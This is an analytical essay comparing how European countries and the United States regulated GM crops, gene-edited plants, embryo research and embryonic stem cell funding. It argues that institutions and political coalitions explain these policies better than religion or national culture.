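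Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, put more weight on campaign groups and divisions within industry. In their account, European environmental and consumer groups used public alarm to threaten food companies' reputations. Large supermarket chains were especially vulnerable. They sold food under their own names and earned nothing extra from GM ingredients, so they had little reason to defend those ingredients to angry customers. Once retailers stopped supporting the seed companies, governments no longer faced a united industry asking for approvals. In the United States, farmers, food processors and seed companies mostly stayed on the same side.

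The United States also had a much larger biotechnology industry. Lynch and Vogel cited figures for 1996–97 of 485 companies with revenue of $3.1 billion in the EU, and about 1,300 with $18.6 billion in the United States. These totals seem to cover biotechnology as a whole, so they are limited evidence about the seed industry. Still, an American politician who wanted to restrict GM crops would have faced opposition from a larger industry than a European counterpart would have, as well as from farmers who had already bought the seed.

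Public opinion still matters in this account, alongside business interests. Supermarkets turned against genetically modified food because their customers objected to it or were expected to. European attitudes influenced governments partly through supermarkets, and only because campaigners had organised the opposition.

 

American exporters tended to explain the halt as trade protection, but a government trying to protect its farmers would not have chosen this policy. The exporters had a lot at stake, since farm exports were worth $50 billion a year, more than 7% of all American exports, according to Bereano and Kraus's *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*. The halt kept out most American maize, but European seed companies lost sales too, and Europe went on importing GM soy to feed its livestock. The halt cost European farmers little, which may help to explain why it lasted but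 is a poor explanation of why it began.

### Is Europe simply more cautious?

*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a workshop paper that draws on David Vogel's work with Lynch, attributes the split over GM food largely to recent changes in the European politics of risk. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that European rules often overtook them from about 1990. If he is right, a more cautious European temperament is unlikely to explain the split, because it should have made European rules on most risks stricter in the earlier decades too.

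A 1958 American law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the dose and however useful the additive. Americans evidently had no lasting cultural objection to absolute rules about food.

Vogel's evidence consists mostly of well-known disputes, which may not be typical. James Hammitt and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem by listing almost 3,000 risks and drawing 100 at random. For each one, they judged whether Europe or the United States regulated it more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. Regulation shifted modestly towards greater European strictness after about 1990, which gives Vogel some support, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change.

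A random sample gives an obscure industrial chemical the same weight as GM food, so the study can't show whether Europe or the United States was more cautious about the risks that people argued over. It is still strong evidence against a general European temperament. Using the GM dispute to predict European policy on another risk in the sample would have worked little better than chance.

### England and the EU change course

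Genome editing, a newer technique, reopened the argument. It lets scientists change DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way were GMOs under the 2001 directive, although older methods of causing mutations, which had a long safety record, remained exempt. American officials had already let companies sell an edited mushroom that doesn't turn brown and an edited maize without special oversight.

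*The worsening divergence of biotechnology* (2023) argues that such differences last because each country has a "risk culture". Once people in a cautious country see a technology as too risky, it argues, new evidence of safety rarely changes their minds. European reluctance over GM crops is one of its examples. When the article came out on 30 August 2023, England had already passed a law to loosen its rules, in March, and the European Commission had proposed to loosen the EU's, in July.

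England relaxed its rules on gene-edited plants before the EU did because leaving the EU allowed it to. Boris Johnson, in his first speech as prime minister in 2019, promised to free British bioscience from "anti-genetic modification rules", but EU law still applied. The government opened a consultation in January 2021, one week after the transition period for leaving the EU ended. Most individuals who replied wanted edited plants to stay under GMO rules, though they had chosen to take part and may not have been typical of the public. The government went ahead anyway. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act became law in 2023, and its rules for plants took effect in England in November 2025. It covers plants with genetic changes that traditional breeding could also have produced.

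British governments had favoured GM crops since the 1990s, and Brexit freed them from the EU rules that had constrained them. England's change of law can therefore be explained without any change of attitude among ministers or the public.

The EU's change is more surprising, because the same institutions had to reverse themselves. The reform covers plants made by two new genomic techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis inserts genetic material that breeders could already have obtained by crossing related plants. It puts these plants into two categories:

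- Category 1 plants could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Once a national authority has checked that the changes fall within set limits on size and number, the plant escapes GMO law.
- Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under GMO law. So do edited plants designed to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, however small the change.

The reform also keeps the old law for plants that carry genes from species they could not breed with. These are the GM crops that Europeans argued about in the 1990s.

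The European Commission reports that Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules.

### What changed governments' minds

Part of the official case for reform is that rules based on how a plant was made can be hard to enforce. According to the recitals of *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), laboratory tests cannot distinguish some edited plants from ordinary ones with the same DNA. A port inspector could not tell whether a shipment of such plants broke the law.

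The rest of the case is about competition and supply. The recitals mention food security, climate change, the competitiveness of European farming and the EU's "strategic autonomy". These could be respectable terms for what lobbyists wanted, and there was plenty of lobbying. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reported that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, welcomed the vote. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reported that a coalition of 30 organisations from across the food industry did too. Bernauer and Meins attributed the halt of the 1990s to a split in the industry, and much of the industry was united again when the reform passed.

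The promised plants are also easier to defend, because low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize are more obviously useful to the public than crops that survive weedkiller, which Parliament insisted on keeping out of Category 1. If much of the earlier opposition arose because people saw no benefit in GM crops, this could have made governments less afraid of their voters. It doesn't show that Europeans have come to like GM food, and the governments left the old rules on it unchanged.

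The reform narrowly passed in the Council on 21 April 2026. According to Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GMOs, 18 of the 27 governments voted in favour, representing 66.59% of the EU's population, when the threshold is 65%. If Sweden or Greece had changed sides, the vote would have failed.

The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voting against, with Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstaining. All five governments that had announced the 1999 blockade voted in favour. This was not a complete reversal, because the vote concerned a different kind of plant. Still, a forecaster who had read the 1999 positions as reflecting cultural differences within Europe would have wrongly predicted the votes of all five.

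The votes don't divide along religious lines either. Most of the six opponents have Catholic majorities or large Catholic populations, but so do Poland, Ireland, Italy, Spain and Portugal, which voted in favour. The rise of the far right doesn't explain the split, although *Review 606*, from the campaign group GMWatch, links it to the loosening of the rules. Nationalist politicians have been among the critics of GMOs in central Europe, and Hungary's 2011 constitution promises an agriculture free of them.

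Five of the six opponents explained their votes in statements attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They asked for risk assessments, labels and a right for each country to refuse the plants, as countries have been able to do with GM crops since 2015. Austria added that patents might drive small plant breeders out of business, and that organic farmers, whom the reform bars from using edited plants, would face heavy costs if the plants weren't labelled. Croatia said that lawmakers should consider public opinion. None argued that editing a plant is wrong in itself, but some may still hold that view. EU law gives governments stronger grounds for objecting over risk and consumer choice, so they may prefer to present a moral objection in those terms.

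Maike Mühlböck and Jale Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, used earlier Council votes on GMOs to examine how governments respond to different domestic interests. In Austria, public opinion is hard to separate from economic interest. Organic farms cover about a quarter of the country's farmland, and its food companies sell many products with a "GM-free" label. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), the companies' association, ARGE Gentechnik-frei, urged the government to support a legal challenge to the reform. These companies have a financial interest in the old rules because Austrian shoppers disliked GM food enough to pay for an alternative. They would have reason to defend those rules even if that attitude, which dates from the 1990s, faded.

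Slovakia brought the challenge against Parliament and the Council. GMWatch reported in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that the case appeared on the Court of Justice's website on 23 September 2026, along with a separate case by German organic plant breeders. Slovakia had told the Council that it objected mainly to the lack of labels on Category 1 plants and the food made from them.

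## Embryo research laws in Britain, Germany and Italy

A country's religion is a poor guide to its law on embryo research, though the moral explanation should fit this case better than it fit GM crops, because the main objection is openly moral and churches campaigned on it. In 1990, Britain decided to license research on human embryos and Germany made it a crime. Italy, which is far more Catholic than Germany, had no law on it until 2004, when it adopted a ban similar to Germany's.

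### Britain chose licences and a time limit

In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and for research on the resulting embryos. The committee's 1984 report addressed how people should treat embryos without trying to settle when human life acquires full moral worth. It recommended allowing licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

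Two facts about early development supported that limit. Until about day 14 an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is arguably not yet an individual. The primitive streak, which appears around then, marks where a single body will form. Before then the embryo also has no trace of a nervous system, so it cannot feel pain. *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States* (Banchoff, 2008) reports that American bioethicists made both arguments too.

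Neither argument is conclusive. An embryo that can split into twins may still be one individual before it splits, as a flatworm is. The arguments also support different limits. Twinning gives a reason to stop at around day 14, whereas the absence of pain would allow research for weeks longer. Nobody had to choose between these limits in 1984, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive to day 14.

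The report didn't immediately persuade Parliament. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990, after a long campaign by scientists and patients, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. British moral culture can't have changed that much in five years, so a forecaster who relied on it would have had trouble predicting both votes.

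Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Martani and Eichinger (2025) describe its procedure in *Governance of research with supernumerary embryos, stem cells and embryo-models*, a report for the Swiss government on seven European countries. Researchers first get approval from a local ethics committee. The HFEA then inspects the laboratory and sends the proposal to outside reviewers, and its licensing committee usually decides within four months. The project must serve a purpose listed in the law, and the researchers must show that it requires embryos. Parliament added the study of serious disease to the list in 2001, after scientists had learned to derive embryonic stem cells.

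British researchers may also create embryos for a project instead of using those left over from IVF. Clinics had about 500,000 embryos in storage by 2019, but patients donated fewer than 700 to research that year. Donors must consent to a specific project. The HFEA wants to change this rule so that a research bank can hold donated embryos until researchers need them.

### Germany's ban had secular support

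Germany's first IVF baby was born in 1982, and the government set up a working group under Ernst Benda, a former head of the constitutional court. In 1985 the group recommended making it a crime to create embryos for research but allowing some experiments on leftover ones. Parliament went further with the Embryo Protection Act, passed in 1990 and in force from 1991, which banned all research that destroys embryos and set prison terms of up to three years.

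Germany's Protestant and Catholic churches both supported a ban, and their opposition to embryo research was absolute. The main Protestant body, the Evangelical Church in Germany, stated in 1984 that an embryo, even at its first cell division, has the same ethical quality as a fetus early in pregnancy. It later joined the Catholic bishops in their first joint policy declaration, which rejected using human life merely as a means to any research goal, however great.

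The secular left reached the same conclusion because of Germany's history under the Nazis, when doctors experimented on prisoners and killed disabled patients. The first article of the 1949 constitution declared human dignity inviolable in response to such crimes. Banchoff argues that this history gave Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens a shared way to think about embryos. Greens who were indifferent to church doctrine could still believe that letting scientists destroy human life for a good cause ignored the lesson of those crimes. Only the small Free Democratic Party favoured some research.

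Germany therefore shows that a country can pass a restrictive law without a devout public. The case doesn't rule out religious influence, because the churches and the secular parties both supported restrictions. Their agreement may have mattered more than either group's views alone, since it left scientists with few political allies.

The Nazi past is not a complete explanation either. Germany had the same history in 1985, when Benda's group was prepared to allow research on leftover embryos. Rothmayr (2006) found in *Explaining Restrictive ART Policies in Switzerland and Germany* that Switzerland, which had no Nazi past, banned egg donation, surrogate motherhood and the genetic testing of embryos before implantation, as Germany did. In the Swiss parliament, support for strict rules also came from both religious conservatives and people on the left who distrusted technology.

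Germany and Switzerland differed on the use of leftover embryos. Swiss law lets researchers take stem cells from them, and 66.4% of Swiss voters approved this in a 2004 referendum. German history might explain the difference, but two countries are too few to be sure.

There is also some doubt about how broad the German consensus was. Banchoff says majorities in the Christian Democratic, Social Democratic and Green parliamentary parties supported the 1990 Act, but Rothmayr reports that the governing coalition passed it against the votes of the opposition. The opposition parties may have favoured a research ban and still voted against the bill, which also regulated fertility treatment. But the vote was less united than the phrase "religious-secular consensus" suggests.

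Rothmayr gives a constitutional explanation for the Act's severe form. In 1990 the federal parliament had no general power to regulate reproductive medicine. Granting it that power required a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which was not reached until 1994. Parliament did have power over criminal law, so it wrote the rules as criminal prohibitions. German federalism therefore accounts for some of the difference between Britain's licensing system and Germany's prison sentences.

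The constitution has also made the ban hard to change. The constitutional court cited the dignity of life in the womb when it struck down abortion laws in 1975 and 1993. Banchoff notes that, as of 2008, the court had never decided whether those rulings also cover embryos in a laboratory. Constitutional protection for these embryos rests on what Martani and Eichinger call the dominant view among constitutional lawyers. Opponents of reform can still appeal to dignity to end the argument, because German law does not let anyone weigh dignity against medical benefits.

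The German public seems more flexible than the law. A 2023 survey for the German Stem Cell Network found that a majority supported research on embryos and embryonic stem cells, about half supported reforming the law, and about 30% opposed liberalisation. The network has an interest in the result, so the figures deserve some caution. Critics point out that clinics are allowed to let leftover embryos die but not to give them to researchers. Germany has an estimated 50,000 or more embryos in frozen storage. Work on a broader reform of reproductive law stopped when the government changed in 2025. The research ban remains in force, though a separate law covers imported stem cells.

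### Italy's ban survived because people stayed at home

Italy debated how to regulate embryos for two decades before it legislated. A government commission in the 1980s proposed giving embryos a legal right to life, but the proposal did not become law. In the 1990s Christian democrats wanted the tightest possible restrictions, while social democrats wanted a law that only protected women from exploitation, and neither side could pass a bill.

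Stem cell research revived the argument around 2000. A commission under the Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco supported liberal rules, but members close to Christian democratic politics opposed them. They and their allies asked why Italy should fund divisive research on embryonic stem cells when it could use adult ones, which come from tissue such as bone marrow. This turned a moral dispute into a scientific one about which cells had more promise. The tactic was shrewd because it could persuade even voters who did not care about the Church's view of embryos that the research was unnecessary. A new government then shelved the commission's findings.

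Italy's parliament passed Law 40 in 2004. It regulates fertility treatment, and its article 13 prohibits research on human embryos. Supporters of scientific freedom forced a referendum in June 2005 to repeal parts of the law, including the research ban. Such a vote counts only if at least half the electorate takes part, so church leaders and their allies urged people to abstain instead of voting no, with the message that "life cannot be put to vote". Turnout was below 30%, so the ban survived.

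Supporters of the law could do better by abstaining than by voting against repeal. Suppose 30% of the electorate wants repeal, 25% wants to keep the law, and everyone else stays at home. If both camps vote, turnout is 55% and repeal wins. If the law's supporters stay at home too, turnout is 30%, short of the majority required for a valid referendum, and the law survives. People who did not vote because they were indifferent or busy also helped the abstention campaign.

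The result is therefore weak evidence that Italians opposed embryo research. It may even be weak evidence of the Church's influence. The Church had urged voters to abstain, but referendums in 1997, 1999, 2000 and 2003, on subjects such as electoral law and employment, had also missed the turnout threshold.

Martani and Eichinger cite surveys suggesting that many Italians would accept embryo research, and a small study at one fertility clinic in which most patients would have donated embryos if the law allowed it. They ask whether political deadlock explains the ban better than public opposition. The survey evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, but later events fit the deadlock explanation. Constitutional court rulings led to several changes in Law 40's rules on fertility treatment, while the research ban stayed. In 2024, a society of reproductive specialists proposed allowing embryo donation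 for research, with no visible result.

### Catholic countries with different laws

Belgium started from much the same position as Italy. It was historically Catholic, Christian democrats had belonged to every government since 1958, and coalitions that included them avoided legislating on embryos. In 1999 socialists, liberals and greens formed a government without the Christian democrats, and by 2003 Belgium had one of Europe's most permissive embryo laws. Its federal commission on embryo research can stop a project only by a two-thirds vote. Scientists may create embryos when the research can't be done with leftover ones, although created embryos make up less than 10% of those they use.

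Belgium and Italy therefore ended up at opposite ends of the range largely because of who was in power when the deadlock broke. Christian democrats had helped to block a law in both countries for years, which fits the idea of a church or its allies as a veto player. But the veto only delayed the decision, and the next government could decide either way.

France relaxed its restrictions on embryo research gradually. Its 1994 bioethics laws banned the research but required parliament to re-examine the laws every five years. A 2004 revision kept the ban but added exceptions, which let legislators permit some research without appearing to abandon the principle behind the ban. In 2013 parliament replaced the ban with a system of authorisation, and in 2021 it allowed research into basic biology as well as medicine. French scientists still may not create embryos for research.

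*Embryo Politics* (Banchoff, 2011) gives national histories and institutions a central place in explaining the debates in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. France and Germany illustrate the importance of institutions. Both began with strict laws in the 1990s, but the French law's review clause gave reformers a regular opportunity to seek changes that German reformers, facing a constitutional principle, never had.

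The Netherlands, which has both Protestant and Catholic traditions, permits research on leftover embryos under a 2002 law that also banned creating embryos for research. The law described the ban as temporary and allowed the government to lift it by decree, but it remains in force more than 20 years later. A plan to relax the ban failed after a coalition that included a small Christian party took office in 2017, and parliament was debating a new proposal in September 2025.

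The table gives the rules in Martani and Eichinger's seven countries at the end of 2025, with each country's historical religious background added.

| Country | Religious background | Research on leftover embryos | Creating embryos for research | Who approves projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Catholic | Allowed | Allowed as a last resort | Ethics committee and federal commission |
| Sweden | Lutheran | Allowed | Allowed | Ordinary ethics review |
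| United Kingdom | Mainly Protestant | Allowed | Allowed | Ethics committee and HFEA |
| France | Catholic | Allowed | Banned | National biomedicine agency |
| Netherlands | Protestant and Catholic | Allowed | Banned | Central research committee |
| Germany | Protestant and Catholic | Banned | Banned | None |
| Italy | Catholic | Banned | Banned | None |

The two mainly Protestant countries are both permissive, which is consistent with Fink's finding that religion has some influence. But the three Catholic countries cover the whole range from permissive to restrictive, so a forecaster could have predicted very little about a country's law from knowing that it was Catholic.

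Public opinion doesn't predict the countries' laws much better. In a 2013 survey 51% of Swedes approved of embryo research, and in a 2020 survey about 65% of the Dutch supported or somewhat supported research on leftover embryos, yet Sweden has the looser law. GMJ News' *European Public Backs State-Funded Fertility Care and Embryo Research, Survey Finds* (2026) reports broad support across Europe in a more recent survey. The questions differed, and all three surveys came years after the laws. The German ban may have matched public opinion in 1990 and stayed in force after opinion changed.

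Martani and Eichinger conclude that permissive and restrictive countries recognise the same ethical problems but resolve them differently, some by banning whole categories of research and others by examining each project. This usefully corrects the idea that permissive countries don't care about embryos, but it probably understates the moral disagreement. A licensing committee that weighs a project's benefits already assumes that benefits can justify destroying an embryo, which an absolutist denies.

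### Why the 14-day rule spread

All five countries in the table that permit the research stop it at 14 days, although their laws treat the embryo differently. British law defines "embryo" broadly enough to include an egg during fertilisation. Sweden's law avoids the word and regulates "fertilised eggs", because its drafters thought an embryo exists only after implantation. Dutch law gives unborn life more protection as it develops. French legislators left the embryo undefined because they couldn't agree on its status. The 14-day rule let each country set a limit without resolving these differences.

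The 14-day rule is also easy to follow and enforce. An inspector can compare the date of fertilisation in a laboratory's records with the date when the experiment ended, whereas a limit such as "before the embryo becomes a person" would be disputed for every project. Under British law, researchers must stop sooner if the primitive streak appears before day 14.

For decades the 14-day limit hardly restricted research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, notes that nobody could grow a human embryo to day 14 when Parliament adopted the rule. The law therefore gave scientists permission for experiments they could do and ruled out only those they couldn't. France, which put the limit into law only in 2021, is a partial exception. Laboratories could get close to day 14 by then, but earlier French guidance had recommended stopping at day 7, so the new rule gave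 researchers more time.

People could also support the 14-day limit for incompatible reasons. Some thought that individuality begins when an embryo can no longer split into twins, while others cared only about whether it could feel pain. A person uneasy about all embryo research might still prefer a firm limit to none. But people who believe that an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation could not accept the compromise. Germany and Italy had banned the research outright, so they did not need a 14-day limit. Countries that disagreed about why embryos matter adopted the rule, but only after they had agreed to allow some research.

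### When laboratories reached the limit

In 2016, research teams in Britain and the United States grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped to comply with the 14-day rule. The rule now constrained research, because organs begin to form in the weeks after day 14 and researchers want to study that period to understand miscarriages and conditions present from birth.

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion of the limit. It did not set a new limit, and its guidelines can't override national law, so scientists in countries with a legal limit still had to obey it.

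The Health Council of the Netherlands then proposed 28 days in 2023, and Sweden's National Council on Medical Ethics and Britain's HFEA did the same in 2024. The Dutch government replied that it would keep the 14-day rule for now. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a British maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. Parliament has not adopted this proposal, so the legal limit in Britain remains 14 days.

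The case for extending the limit to 28 days relies on only some of the reasons for the original rule. The Swedish council argued that an embryo at 28 days has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. The twinning argument does not support an extension, because the embryo becomes an individual two weeks earlier. The argument from pain is also weaker under a later limit. The Nuffield Council wants researchers to be able to study the closing of the neural tube, which later develops into the brain and spinal cord. An embryo at that stage already has the beginnings of a nervous system, though it may be unable to feel pain.

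In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questions whether the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. She suggests that it may have been only a symbol of what the public would accept, and that scientists asked to change it once they could reach the limit. She also points out that the public learns about the likely benefits of the research from the scientists who stand to gain from it, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated.

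Her account of the rule's origins is persuasive, but since 2016 the rule's effects have been more than symbolic. Scientists stopped experiments they could have continued, and at the end of 2025 none of the seven countries had raised its limit. Her point about incentives is stronger. Norah Fogarty of King's College London replies in effect that researchers can't understand conditions that arise after day 14 without studying the stages when they arise. That is a good reason to expect new knowledge, but it doesn't show how soon treatments would follow.

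### Embryos made without eggs or sperm

The time limit on embryo research worked because anyone could check it, but it is much harder to apply to embryo models. Scientists can now make these structures, which resemble an early embryo, from stem cells without using an egg or sperm. Some models imitate only part of an embryo, while others imitate the whole. A model has no date of fertilisation, so there is no obvious day to start counting from, and it may not pass through the same stages as an embryo in the same order.

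People who agreed on the 14-day limit for embryo research may also disagree about embryo models, because their reasons for the limit lead to different conclusions about models. Those who value an embryo because it could become a child may see little reason to protect a model that never could. For those concerned with the capacity for pain, how scientists made the structure is irrelevant, and a model with developing brain tissue could deserve more protection than an early embryo.

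Governments had only begun to respond by the end of 2025. Of the seven countries, only France had rules that directly addressed embryo models. Researchers there must declare their plans to the national biomedicine agency, which can object. In 2024 the agency proposed a separate system that would let models develop to the equivalent of 28 days but ban placing them in a womb. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision of the bioethics law might mean for models and embryos.

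A Dutch bill would instead count a model that fully imitates an intact embryo as an embryo and apply the same 14-day limit. In Britain, the Nuffield Council proposed in 2024 that the law mention models but regulate them separately, starting with a temporary scheme in which regulators could learn from supervised research. The University of Cambridge had published a voluntary code of practice earlier that year.

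The issue has seemed less urgent in Belgium, where scientists have plenty of donated embryos and the law allows them to use them in research. They therefore use embryo models to supplement their work rather than to get around a ban.

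## Embryonic stem cell research in the United States, Germany and Asia

Politicians who can't agree on whether destroying an embryo is wrong may still agree on who should pay for the research, or on which cells scientists may use. The United States never banned embryonic stem cell research nationally, but its politicians fought over federal grants. Germany had already made it a crime to take the cells from embryos, but it let scientists import cells that foreign laboratories had made before a certain date. Compromise is easier on money and dates because negotiators can settle on a point between their positions, which they can't do with the moral status of an embryo.

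### American rules about money

In 1996 Congress attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and has renewed it every year since. According to NIH's *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy*, federal money may not pay for creating embryos for research, or for research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. The amendment does not apply to private money. A company paid for the work when scientists in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

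The Clinton administration then decided that NIH could fund experiments on the cells once someone else had destroyed the embryo, on the grounds that a stem cell is not an embryo. Guidelines issued in August 2000 allowed grants for work on cells that privately funded researchers had taken from frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment. The journalist Powledge, in *NIH issues US embryonic stem cell guidelines, at last*, called this "ethical hair-splitting".

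George W. Bush became president before NIH had awarded any of these grants. On 9 August 2001 he limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so one embryo can supply researchers for decades. Bush said more than 60 lines existed, but only about 20 became available to researchers. His policy was stricter than the 2000 guidelines, but it led to the first federal grants for this research. In 2006 and 2007 he vetoed bills that would have funded work on newer lines from leftover embryos.

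Opponents of the research could not get a national ban. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw the cloning of human embryos, even for research, but the Senate never agreed. A few states, including South Dakota, banned research that destroys embryos. In November 2004, by contrast, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and made doing such research a constitutional right. The campaign had promised cures and jobs, so the vote reflects support for those benefits as well as moral views on embryos.

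President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit in March 2009. The Dickey-Wicker amendment still applied, so private money paid for new cell lines and federal money paid for experiments on them, much as in 2000. Opponents sued, and in 2010 a federal judge halted the grants because he thought research on the cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryo. An appeals court overturned his order in 2011, accepting NIH's view that the amendment did not cover later work on the cells.

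### Germany's cut-off date

Germany's Embryo Protection Act did not mention imported embryonic stem cells, and in 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle sought public money for a project that needed them. Some politicians thought the omission amounted to permission, while others called it a loophole. The funding agency postponed its decision to let parliament decide first. A parliamentary committee opposed imports, but most members of the government's National Ethics Council favoured allowing them under strict conditions.

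In January 2002 the German parliament chose a compromise between a complete ban on importing embryonic stem cells and a permissive system. According to Clinica's *Germany passes law on stem cell research*, members later passed the resulting law by 360 votes to 190. The Stem Cell Act prohibits these imports but allows exceptions for important research that has no alternative. The original Act allowed imports only of cells that foreign laboratories had made before 1 January 2002, six months before the law took effect. The cells also had to come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and the donors could not have been paid.

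Parliament chose a cutoff date in the past so that German demand would not cause anyone abroad to destroy an embryo. Taupitz's *The German Stem Cell Act* describes how the restriction became more limiting as the permitted cells aged. Laboratories had grown the old lines on layers of animal cells, which created a risk of infection if doctors put the lines into patients. Many also came with patent agreements that gave foreign companies a share of the results. German scientists who collaborated with colleagues abroad on newer lines risked prosecution, even if the work was legal where it took place.

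Parliament considered five bills in 2008, ranging from a complete ban on imports to removing the cut-off date. It voted 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007 and limit the law to cells in Germany. Robert Zollitsch, the head of Germany's Catholic bishops, responded that "killing embryos will never be justifiable", as The Local's *Germany liberalizes stem cell research* (2008) reported. Hans Schöler, a leading stem cell scientist, would have preferred no cut-off date but was glad he could continue working.

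### Were the compromises coherent?

German critics compared the use of imported cells to receiving stolen goods. Others thought it arbitrary to allow a cell line made in December 2001 but forbid one made a month later, since making either one destroyed an embryo.

These objections are strong if it is always wrong to benefit from a wrong. But someone might believe only that people must not cause or encourage further wrongs. A cut-off date in the past fits this belief well, because a law cannot cause or encourage the destruction of embryos that happened before it was passed. Taupitz points out that fertility treatment in Germany also relies on knowledge from destructive embryo research abroad. Germans who reject every benefit of such research would have to give up the treatment too.

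Some religious opponents had reasoned in the same way before either government chose a date. In testimony published in the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (2000), the Greek Orthodox priest Demetrios Demopulos said that no goal could justify sacrificing an embryo. But he accepted that scientists could use the existing cell lines to heal people, since regret would not undo what had happened. Bush's policy was similarly meant to support medical research without encouraging the destruction of more embryos.

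Germany's cutoff date for imported cell lines was coherent in principle, but it probably protected few embryos. Taupitz argues that laboratories make cell lines for a worldwide market and can multiply them indefinitely, so German orders were unlikely to cause any extra destruction. German criminal law already prohibited researchers in Germany from taking part in the destruction of embryos abroad. Moving the date also weakened its purpose, because a foreign laboratory could then reasonably expect parliament to move it again, and could make new lines for future German customers. If Germany was too small a market for this to matter, as Taupitz's argument suggests, the original date was hardly needed either.

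The American compromise left private laboratories free to destroy embryos. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid spending taxpayers' money on something many of them consider wrong. It is much harder to defend if an embryo has the same right to life as a child, because governments normally ban the killing of children rather than just refusing to fund it. Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian from the United Church of Christ, a liberal Protestant denomination, told the National Bioethics Advisory Commission that his church was open to embryo research. He quoted a report in which one of its committees opposed leaving privately funded work largely unregulated, on the grounds that this avoided a difficult public debate.

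A different criticism of Obama's policy is that federal grants for work on new lines increase demand for them, even though private money pays for destroying the embryos. NIH reduced this problem by requiring that the embryos be left over from fertility treatment, so most would have been thrown away anyway. An absolutist would not accept that reply, but Demopulos objected to an earlier step, fertility clinics' creation of more embryos than they would use.

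### The European Union's common budget

The EU had to decide whether its research budget for 2007 to 2013, worth about €50 billion, should fund embryonic stem cell research. If it did, taxpayers in countries that banned embryo research would help pay for work on the cells elsewhere, a problem that had not arisen under national laws. Austria, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovakia signed a declaration against such funding in November 2005. Mallinder (2006) reported that the seven together had enough votes to block the whole programme.

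Stem cell projects had received only 0.4% of EU health research funding under the previous programme, according to CORDIS's *Stem cell compromise allows approval of FP7 by Council*. But ministers had to approve the budget as a whole, so a government that wanted to stop this research would also have to hold up money for energy, transport and computing. Tying separate questions together in one negotiation is called issue linkage. It gave the objectors more influence than their concern about 0.4% of a health budget would normally have had, but it also made that influence harder to use.

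The ministers reached an agreement on 24 July 2006. The European Commission promised not to propose EU funding for projects that destroyed embryos, even to obtain stem cells, but the EU could fund later work on the cells. The United States divided funding in almost the same way. Projects also had to follow the law of each country involved. Germany's research minister, Annette Schavan, accepted the deal because it offered "no financial incentive for the killing of embryos". Germany's own cut-off date was also meant to avoid such an incentive.

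Italy also dropped its opposition, although its domestic ban on embryo research had survived a referendum a year earlier. A centre-left government had taken office in May 2006, which explains the switch better than any change in Italian Catholicism. Times Higher Education's *Seventh Research Framework Programmes* (2006) lists Austria, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Slovakia as voting against. These five countries couldn't block the deal without Germany and Italy.

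Religion fits this vote better than it fits the votes on gene-edited plants, because all five opponents have large Catholic populations. But Catholic Ireland, Spain and Portugal did not vote with them. Of the five, only Austria and Slovakia also opposed the looser rules on gene-edited plants in 2026.

The agreement left researchers with unequal access to the money. Although Germany helped pay for the projects, DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* notes that German law let the country's scientists use EU support for stem cell research in only a few cases.

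### Religion and public opinion

Americans were no more hostile to stem cell research than Europeans when these disputes were at their height. In *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research*, Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues (2017) compared 2005 surveys of about 25,000 people in 25 EU countries, 2,000 in Canada and 1,200 in the United States. Some questions went to only half of the European and Canadian samples, and the main analysis used 10,761 people.

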